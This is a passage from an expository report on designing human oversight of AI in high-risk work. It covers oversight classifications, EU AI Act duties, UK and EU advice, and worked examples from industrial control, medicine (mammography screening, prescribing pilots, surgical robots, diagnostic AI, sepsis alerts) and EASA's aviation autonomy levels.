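- **Endpoint action:** the machine makes one real query at the end, and the answer is the output, *f*(*h*(*x*)).
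- **Involved interaction:** the machine makes several real queries, which can depend on earlier answers. It asks *q*₁ = *h*₁(*x*), then *q*₂ = *h*₂(*x*, *f*(*q*₁)), and so on until it reaches an output.

In computability theory, a reduction solves one problem using answers to another. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which uses one answer and then stops. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which can use any number of answers. Trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, which the machine computes without any answer from the person.

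If the heater's AI proposes 62% power and the operator can only accept or reject it, the setup is trivial monitoring. If the AI offers three settings and the operator picks one, it is endpoint action. If the AI asks whether sensor 12 is reliable, then whether a cold delivery is due, and works out a setting from the answers, it is involved interaction. Baum and Laux would say the operator who can only accept or reject is in the loop, since nothing happens without approval, but the formal classification shows how little that operator can influence the setting.

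Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not account for human limits. A machine that asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions could in theory replace them with a single choice at the end among all 1,048,576 combinations of answers. A person who could answer the 20 questions couldn't choose sensibly from a list that long.

Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They expect trivial monitoring to suffer most from fatigue, automation bias and a reluctance to stop the machine. Endpoint action depends on a single judgement, which a confusing screen or a short deadline can spoil. Involved interaction gives people more chances to catch errors, but also to get tired or lose track of who is doing what. The categories come from consultations with start-ups and earlier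 research rather than accident counts, so nobody yet knows how often each setup fails in these ways.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction and argue that trivial monitoring does not meet legal requirements for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. A European court ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA supports part of their argument. The court treated SCHUFA's scores as automated decisions because lenders relied on them so heavily, even though the lenders formally made the decisions. How people use an AI's output can therefore matter more in law than what the design allows them to do.

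The preference for involved interaction seems less convincing for physical processes. An operator can reject a dangerous heater setting without knowing the right one, but needs to know it to replace the setting. Frequent questions could also distract an operator during an emergency. And in the formal model a stop produces no output, whereas a real heater may stay at its last setting.

The classification also shows a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. A machine that asks many questions leaves a record of what went into its decision, which makes the decision easier to explain. But as human and machine contributions become harder to separate, it gets harder to tell which caused a harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

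Good records can make responsibility easier to assign. If a system logs ten yes-or-no answers and always responds to the same inputs in the same way, an investigator can rerun it ten times, changing one answer each time, to see which answers affected the result. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. This works less well if a changed answer leads to a question that nobody answered at the time. Finding the decisive answer doesn't settle who is to blame, because the operator may have answered a misleading question honestly.

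### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these principles into legal duties. Its human oversight duties apply to AI systems that it classifies as "high-risk", a category that differs from high-risk work. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the category includes safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. It also includes software that sorts job applications, which is unlikely to injure anyone. A team therefore has to check the Act's lists instead of assuming that a dangerous system is on them.

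Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the organization that develops the system and puts it on the market. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal newsletter In Principle, explains that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use and prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

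Article 14 also lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do. The heater's provider might meet the list like this:

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | A list of the conditions the AI was tested in, and a warning outside them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice with realistic errors that this AI has made |
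| Interpret the output correctly | A forecast with its range and the cause the AI has inferred |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A manual setting that takes effect immediately |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A tested shutdown that does not depend on the AI |

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue about what they must do. The Act sets much stricter rules for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

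The Act names automation bias. Overseers must be able to remain aware that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But awareness may not change what people do. Physicians trained to evaluate language models critically still performed worse when some of the advice was wrong.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also points out that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although deployers often control contextual causes of automation bias, such as a heavy workload. It adds that the duty is difficult to enforce because a regulator can't easily establish whether someone was "aware" of a bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording, but results from seeded-error tests would be better evidence because they show which errors overseers catch.

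Under Article 26, deployers have matching duties to use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor it and keep its logs. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not set a maximum workload, so a pharmacist with the necessary competence, training and authority could still be approving 180 prescriptions an hour, with only 20 seconds for each. A sensible reading of "support" would include enough time.

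The Act does not explicitly require deployers to ensure human oversight. *In Principle* concludes that they still could not leave a high-risk system unsupervised, because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and deployers must follow those instructions. That seems the better reading, given the Act's stated purpose, but it leaves a gap if the provider omits the measures from the instructions.

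In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The same reform changed how the Act applies to some products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation, though the European Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules. Where laws for products such as medical devices already contain similar AI requirements, the Commission can limit the Act's application. Aviation products come mainly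 under separate rules. A team therefore has to check which law covers its product before relying on either date.

### British and European advice in late 2026

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It stated that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to "meaningful human involvement". According to Crick, the committee wants reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. The experiments on automation bias suggest that few reviewers would meet this standard without a carefully designed process.

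In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that large AI developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. It wanted responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also recommended prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and duties for each firm in the supply chain based on its role. These recommendations have no legal force. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

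On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They urged the EU to enforce the AI Act and avoid compromising existing legislation, less than five months after it had approved the postponement. They accepted that low-risk uses could move faster but wanted stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also recommended incident reporting and learning from near misses.

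The two bodies agree that dangerous uses need stricter rules, but their advice helps with different design decisions. The British principle helps a team decide who is responsible for what. For the heater, the provider is best able to prevent a bad forecast, and the owner is best able to prevent understaffing. The European emphasis on reversibility helps the team decide which actions need the most protection. A small change in heat is easy to correct, but steam that has escaped from the vent cannot be recovered. Neither body says how many errors an overseer must catch for the oversight to count as effective.

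### Green's argument against relying on oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, questions whether laws should rely on human overseers at all. According to Crick's summary of Green's 2022 article, Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms and found that they often assumed abilities people do not reliably have. Such a policy may even make a flawed system easier to introduce by reassuring people about it.

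Suppose a regulator would reject an AI that errs in 4% of cases but would accept an error rate of 2%. The provider promises that a human reviewer will catch half of the errors without overturning any correct answers, so the regulator approves the system. In practice, the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct answers. The joint error rate is then 4.56%, which is worse than the AI alone. The promise of oversight led the regulator to approve a system it would otherwise have rejected, and the reviewer can be blamed when something goes wrong.

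There are still good reasons to keep the mandates. Some reviewers prevent serious harm, particularly when the errors they catch are much worse than the ones they introduce. Without a legal duty, a company might also save money by leaving out the override, the training or the safe shutdown. And people can be useful even when they correct few errors. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues showing that people may also be there to justify decisions, slow them down or take responsibility for them. A company should not count these roles as error correction.

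EU data protection law restricts the use of machines to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links this rule to an €825 million fine for Uber. The power to impose such a fine gives a regulator some ability to challenge companies whose human oversight is only a formality.

Green's argument is persuasive against a law that only requires a person to be present, but much weaker against one that requires evidence that the person can do the job. Green similarly proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm and show that the planned oversight works before adopting the algorithm. In high-risk work, this would mean testing the person and the AI together before release. The provider could not make up for a failed test by promising closer supervision.

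### A one-page responsibility record

A team can bring the design decisions and test results together in a short record for each important decision. It should complete the record before the system goes into service, and everyone it names should agree to their part. Here are two examples for the heater, again with invented figures:

| Entry | Large increase in heat | Emergency heat cut |
|---|---|---|
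| Decision | Whether to apply an increase that the AI proposes | Whether to cut the heat at the fixed pressure limit |
| Authority | The operator on shift | The cut-off device, which neither the AI nor the operator can block |
| Information | Forecasts with and without the change, the recent trend, any ignored sensor and the mechanical gauge | Pressure from a sensor that the AI does not use |
| Time | The operator needs 2 minutes; the proposal lapses after 10 | The fault becomes dangerous in 45 seconds; an operator would need 50 |
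| Means of intervention | Reject the proposal, enter another setting or start the safe shutdown | None during the event; the safety engineer sets the limit in advance |
| Who answers | The operator for the choice, the owner for staffing and training, the provider for the forecast | The safety engineer for the limit, the owner for testing and maintenance |

The team should attach the evidence for each entry, such as the measured response times, and name someone an injured worker can contact for an explanation or compensation. It also has to recheck the record whenever the model, the equipment or the staffing changes. For instance, if the owner gives the same operator three more vessels to supervise, the operator may no longer have the two minutes for each proposal. The owner then has to provide more staff or change the design, because it isn't fair to hold the operator responsible for a decision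 they had no time to make.

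## Applying the frameworks in medicine

Physicians rarely have the advantages of the heater's operator, who looks after one vessel and can soon see from a gauge whether a setting was right. Patients with the same disease can have very different symptoms (an older person with a serious infection may have no fever, for instance), so an AI that is accurate on average may do badly with a particular group. Feedback may also come late. A radiologist who judges a mammogram normal may not learn for two years that they missed a cancer, and until then nobody can count the error.

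Clinicians also owe duties to individual patients. A plant owner can reasonably accept a few more spoiled batches in exchange for fewer dangerous pressures, but a physician who thinks an AI is wrong about a particular patient can't resolve the disagreement just by noting that the AI is usually right. The patient can also refuse the treatment, whoever recommends it.

Medicine is easier than running a chemical plant in one respect, because many medical decisions allow time for further checks. If a physician and an AI disagree about a shadow on an X-ray, another radiologist can read it or the patient can have a scan, so neither has to overrule the other immediately.

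### Letting the AI decide how many people look

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

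The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University. About a tenth of examinations should receive each score, so 1,000 women need roughly 1,100 readings (900 single and 100 double) instead of the 2,000 needed if two radiologists read every examination. That would be 45% fewer readings, and early results from the trial showed a reduction of 44%.

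The more important results took longer. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, either because the screening missed them or because they grew afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported them more than three years after the last woman joined the trial:

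| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

HealthDay (2026) reports interval-cancer rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the extra detection did not raise the false-alarm rate.

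The gain in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that patients were better protected. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding those earlier may help. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. If the AI had found the same 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better test of whether the arrangement protects patients, even though it takes years to count them.

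In this arrangement the AI has no authority over the diagnosis. A radiologist reads every mammogram, whereas the AI cleared some by itself in the partly automated trial described earlier. But the AI does control how much human attention each woman gets. Its most dangerous mistake is giving a low score to a mammogram that contains a cancer, since this removes the second reader and may reassure the first. A screening programme could guard against that by sending a random 2% of low-scoring examinations to a second reader anyway. This would add 18 readings per 1,000 women and show how often a second reader would have changed the result.

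### Advice that clinicians seldom ask for

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned whole general practices in Britain to receive an AI stethoscope or carry on as usual. The AI looks for signs of heart failure, irregular heartbeat and faulty valves, and the doctor decides whether to send the patient for further tests. A doctor also had to decide to use the AI each time, whereas the Swedish software scored every examination in its group.

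The practices with the stethoscope did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* attributes this mainly to doctors using the device inconsistently. Doctors who used it as intended detected all three conditions considerably faster and more often.

Low use can hide a large effect. Suppose the device doubles the number of diagnoses among patients whose hearts doctors check with it, but they use it for only 5% of the patients who might benefit. Diagnoses across the practice then rise by 5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If doctors used it for 60% of those patients, diagnoses would rise by 60%.

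The doubling may overstate the stethoscope's effect, though, because doctors probably used it when they already suspected heart disease, and such patients would have had more diagnoses even without it. Randomly assigning the practices avoids this problem when comparing all their patients, but not when comparing only the patients who had the examination. So the trial shows that supplying the device was not enough, but leaves some doubt about how much it would achieve if everyone used it.

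Deciding when to consult the AI is itself a function that the design team has to allocate, and a busy general practitioner may be the wrong choice. The patient's record could prompt a check when the patient reports breathlessness and swollen ankles, or a nurse could make the recording before the appointment. The team should also ask doctors why they did not use the device. The reason may be good judgement, such as when the patient has a sprained wrist, or a design fault, such as results taking too long to reach the patient's record.

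### Prescribing within a narrow remit

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues patients' first acne prescriptions. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Acne prescribing is borderline high-risk work, since the wrong cream seldom causes serious injury, but the pilot is a useful example because the AI acts without a doctor's visit.

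The list of drugs the AI may prescribe works like the hard limits on the heater. Isotretinoin, an oral acne drug, can cause severe birth defects. An AI that can prescribe only creams and gels cannot prescribe isotretinoin, however badly it misjudges a patient, so the protection doesn't depend on a physician catching the error.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians' oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. Reviewing a decision afterwards can still protect an acne patient, who can stop using a cream. It would not replace prior approval if the AI were ordering a single large injection.

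A few hundred prescriptions are too few to rule out rare errors. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 prescriptions without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out only those above about 0.6%. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

Sampling is weaker still at protecting individuals. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. Each week's sample has about a 19% chance of including a wrong one. The physician would need around 14 weeks to be 95% sure of seeing one, and by then 28 patients would have received the wrong treatment. The physician could find problems sooner by also checking the cases most likely to go wrong, such as patients who take several other drugs.

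The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's output. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and limits the exemption to services in the approved proposal. These terms make it less likely that the physician who checks the weekly sample will become the crumple zone, blamed for errors in cases outside the sample.

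Utah already had a pilot in which an AI from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Counting by class is a good idea, because success with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence of success with antidepressants. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

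### Surgical robots

Once a surgeon has made an incision, there is much less time for a second look. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published a scale of autonomy for medical robots in *Science Robotics* that many researchers still use:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1: Robot assistance | Steadies or restricts the surgeon's movements | Keeps continuous control |
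| 2: Task autonomy | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and watches |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most products are near the bottom of the scale. Audrey Lee and colleagues used a similar scale, which starts at level 1, to review the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of the 49 robots they found, 86% were at level 1 and only 6% reached level 3. The familiar robots with several arms, which a surgeon moves from a console, are at level 1.

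In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its research robot, SRT-H, had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a person's help. It succeeded every time and corrected its own mistakes. The gallbladders were outside the animals' bodies, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate as high as 31%, which would be too high for surgery.

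The scale has the same weakness as Sheridan and Verplank's, because it uses one number to describe a machine that performs many functions. A robot that mills bone for a knee replacement may cut by itself once the surgeon has approved a plan, but it does not decide whether the patient needs a new knee. Design teams will find it more useful to ask which decisions the surgeon can make in the days before the operation. A surgeon who spends half an hour on a three-dimensional plan of the bone has far more control over the result than one who watches the cutter, ready to stop it.

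### When the AI is the better diagnostician

In most of these arrangements, a physician has the last word on what is wrong with the patient. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 makes that harder to take for granted. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

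| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the AI or the physician starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one after another. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case. A second program, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a five-point scale and counts a 4 or 5 as correct.

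Suppose a physician had the final say over MAI-DxO's diagnoses in 1,000 difficult cases. The AI alone would get 170 wrong. If the physician corrected 20% of those errors but overturned 10% of the right answers, this would remove 34 errors and add 83, for a total of 219. To avoid adding errors overall, this physician could overturn no more than about 4% of the right answers, which would be hard for someone who would solve only 36% of such cases alone. The pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that human review may not improve on the AI alone, as does the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

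There are still good reasons for the physician to keep the final say. A physician who would never have thought of a rare hormonal disease may need only one blood test to confirm it once the AI suggests it. The physician may also know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient is too frail for the proposed operation. The decision also includes whether to treat, and treating a patient for a cancer they don't have can be far worse than waiting a week for another test. Counting errors may therefore understate how much harm a physician prevents by blocking a few dangerous treatments.

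The best arrangement probably uses the time that medicine allows to settle disagreements with a further test. In the example, the physician disagrees with a correct answer from the AI in 83 cases and corrects a wrong one in 34. If a further test decided these 117 cases and was right 90% of the time, about 12 of them would still end in error. Total errors would fall from 219 to about 148, fewer than the AI makes alone. This estimate leaves out disagreements in which both are wrong. The physician would still decide on treatment but would need new evidence to overrule the diagnosis.

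It is unclear how far the Microsoft figures apply to hospitals. The journal publishes cases because they are puzzling, so few involve patients with nothing seriously wrong. An AI that is good at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for ordinary headaches. When a case did not include a test result, the gatekeeper generated a realistic one. Examining a patient and recording the findings is a large part of a physician's skill, but in these cases someone had already done it. The physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could have asked a specialist. The simulation also did not measure whether any patient would have been better off.

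A separate study from April used real emergency records, which removes some of these doubts. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on the records of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, at three points between arrival and admission. The model outperformed practising physicians, although Smithsonian Magazine notes that it worked only from written documentation. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them separately. Neither will see the other's answer, so the study could measure how often each catches the other's errors, which is missing from the calculation above.

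### Dividing diagnostic work by performance

Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the April study, has also proposed a framework with Laura Zwaan and Taro Shimizu that bases the roles of clinicians and AI on how well each performs. This is close to the updated version of Fitts's list, except that medicine has to judge performance by what happens to patients.

To apply the idea, a hospital would compare the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together, separately for each task. Suppose it measured these shares of correct decisions:

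| Task | Clinician | AI | Together | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a wrist fracture on an X-ray | 92% | 93% | 97% | Both read every image |
| Listing possible causes of an unexplained fever | 60% | 82% | 76% | The AI's list stands unless a test rules something out |
| Judging whether a confused patient is safe to go home | 85% | 70% | 84% | The clinician decides without the AI |

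The figures in this example are invented. Requiring a clinician's approval for everything would make a hospital less accurate on the fever, while always following the AI would send some confused patients home too early.

The approach seems right, but the hospital needs thousands of cases for each task and has to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the ranking is reversed, so the hospital has to check at least the groups in which the disease looks different. Nor should the hospital assign every task by performance. A person should explain a terminal diagnosis or accept a patient's refusal of treatment, even if an AI would choose better words.

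### What US rules expect a clinician to review

American law gives software developers a reason to keep the clinician in charge, at least formally. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. The FDA explains the conditions for this exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

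The software must meet all four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The guidance advises developers to meet this last condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it did in testing. The software should also flag anything missing from the patient's record that matters to the result.

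The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This is sensible where there is only one good treatment, since adding bad options would not make clinicians think harder. But a single suggestion also tempts clinicians to approve it automatically, as it did the heater operator.

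The mammography AI and the stethoscope both fail the first condition, so the FDA would treat them as devices, which are permitted but normally require the developer to show the agency that they are safe and effective. The condition about independent review is less clear-cut. A page about the model's training data gives a physician a basis for review, but doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular patient. Under the guidance, urgency is also a reason to doubt that a clinician will review anything independently. Seeded-error tests would be stronger evidence of independent review, as they would be for the EU's rule on automation bias.

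### A worked allocation for sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours, so clinicians have less time for a second look than radiologists do. Its early signs, such as a fast pulse and slightly low blood pressure, are common in patients who don't have it.

An AI that monitors patients' records for sepsis can easily make things worse. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A different system, TREWS, has a better record. In a 2022 study, Roy Adams and colleagues found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This suggests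 that how clinicians respond to an alert matters as much as the alert itself, although the researchers did not assign patients at random and clinicians may respond faster to the clearest cases.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis, and an AI that predicts sepsis with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The AI raises 40 true alerts and 95 false ones. If physicians spent 15 minutes on each alert, the reviews would take almost 34 hours. If nurses first spent five minutes at the bedside for each alert and passed 38 of the true alerts and 20 of the false ones to physicians, the nurses' checks would take about 11 hours and the physicians' reviews about 15. The nurses would wrongly set aside two patients with sepsis, so the AI should raise the alert again if those patients get worse. The AI would miss another ten patients with sepsis, whom staff would have to find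 without its help.

The hospital wants patients to receive antibiotics within 60 minutes of an alert. The nurse needs 10 minutes to respond and check the patient, the physician 20 to examine them and decide, and the ward 25 to prepare and give the drug. That leaves five minutes. If the physician is busy with another emergency, the system has to call someone else after five minutes, because a longer wait would miss the 60-minute target.

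The levels in this table are Sheridan and Verplank's. The hospital would first run the AI in shadow mode to replace the invented figures with its own. It would test staff with planted errors in a simulator, because planting a false alert on a real ward could draw a nurse away from a dying patient.

| Function | What the AI does | What people do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads every new measurement in the record and flags missing ones | Nurses take the measurements and can correct them | Nobody can watch 1,000 records, but the AI can't feel a cold hand |
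| Estimating the risk | Updates the risk hourly and shows which measurements changed | Staff can raise an alert themselves at any time | A silent AI must not reassure anyone |
| First check | Alerts the nurse (level 4) | The nurse examines the patient and passes on the alert or records a reason for not doing so | Five minutes at the bedside removes most false alerts |
| Blood tests | Prepares the order and sends it if the nurse approves (level 5) | The nurse approves | The tests do little harm and save time |
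| Diagnosis and antibiotics | Suggests a drug and warns of allergies (level 4) | The physician decides and can choose another drug | The wrong drug can harm, and the physician may know of another cause |
| Large amounts of fluid | Shows any heart or kidney disease but suggests no amount (level 1 for the amount) | The physician decides and checks the patient again afterwards | Fluid that saves one patient can drown the lungs of another |
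| No response | Calls a second physician after five minutes, then the emergency team, and tells the nurse (level 7) | Whoever answers takes over the patient by name | Calling too many people does less harm than calling nobody |
| Learning from results | Stores each alert with the reason anyone gave for rejecting it | Experts compare it with the final diagnosis before the developer retrains the model | A rejected alert may have been right |

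## Applying the frameworks in aviation

A pilot who doubts an AI just above the runway has to land or climb away within seconds, whereas a physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis can often order another test before acting. An aircraft also can't stop in mid-air while its crew works out what has gone wrong. It can circle or divert to another airport, but both burn fuel, so the crew has limited time.

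Flight crews have much more time for some decisions than for others. Equipment that predicts a collision with another aircraft may give them about 25 seconds' warning, while a crew with a sick passenger over the Atlantic may have an hour to compare airports.

Aviation has some advantages over medicine. Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and return regularly to a simulator, where an instructor can simulate an engine failure without endangering anyone. A team can therefore test takeovers with the pilots who will have to perform them.

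Regulators also have to approve equipment before it flies. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, proving this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Regulators therefore judge software mainly by how engineers developed it, including whether they can trace the code back to requirements. This approach doesn't work for a model whose behaviour comes from its training data, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on data it has not seen before.

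### EASA's levels of AI

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. It is guidance for companies preparing to apply for approval and has no legal force. It classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, building on the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0 for AI that works in the background.

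| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Feedback the AI should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Background information | People; the AI's output is not linked to a decision | People | Nothing to override | None to the crew; records for engineers |
| 1A: Augmentation | The person | The person | The person, by ignoring the AI | Clearer or predicted information, and its limits |
| 1B: Assistance | The person, with options from the AI | The person | The person, by choosing something else | The options and the grounds for them |
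| 2A: Cooperation | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | The AI | The person, for every decision and action | What the AI has decided and is doing, in time to cross-check it |
| 2B: Collaboration | Both, with some decisions left to the AI | Both | The person, for every action | A shared picture of the situation, the plan and who has which task |
| 3A: Safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | The person, for selected decisions, after an alert | An alert that leaves enough time to intervene |
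| 3B: Unsupervised automation | The AI | The AI | Nobody during the operation | None during the operation; records for investigators |

EASA describes feedback most fully for Level 2. The other entries in the last column follow from what the person has to do at each level.

An AI that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is Level 1B. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty, also appears to be Level 1B. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a finalist in an EASA competition. An AI that continues an automatic landing while the pilot can still abandon it and climb away is Level 2A. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that discusses the plan in ordinary language. At Level 3A, one operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert.

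The person is in the loop at Level 1, mostly on the loop at Levels 2 and 3A, and out of it at 3B. The boundary between 2B and 3A matters most for responsibility, because EASA holds the person accountable at Levels 1 and 2. This is fair only if the person can in practice intervene in each action, as the definition assumes.

Issue 02 describes people as carrying out all the actions at Level 1, but elsewhere it allows some automatic action at that level. An applicant who is unsure which level applies has to assume the higher one.

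The classification also gives each system one permanent level, based on the most authority it ever has. An AI that only displays information for most of a flight but configures the aircraft for landing by itself is Level 2A throughout. EASA uses the level to decide how much evidence an applicant must supply, so the most demanding function is the right one to count. A single level would be a poor basis for designing the system, for the same reasons that a single number was a poor description of the heater's AI. The applicant still has to write a separate document, the concept of operations, that describes who does each task, and has to involve future users in the design.

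### Who has which task

EASA distinguishes cooperation from collaboration by whose goal the AI serves and how the work is divided. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach their own goal. The division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the AI reports what it has done, but it doesn't need to share the person's understanding of the situation or hold a conversation. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a common goal, share their understanding of the situation, and change the plan and the division of tasks as they go, which requires two-way communication.

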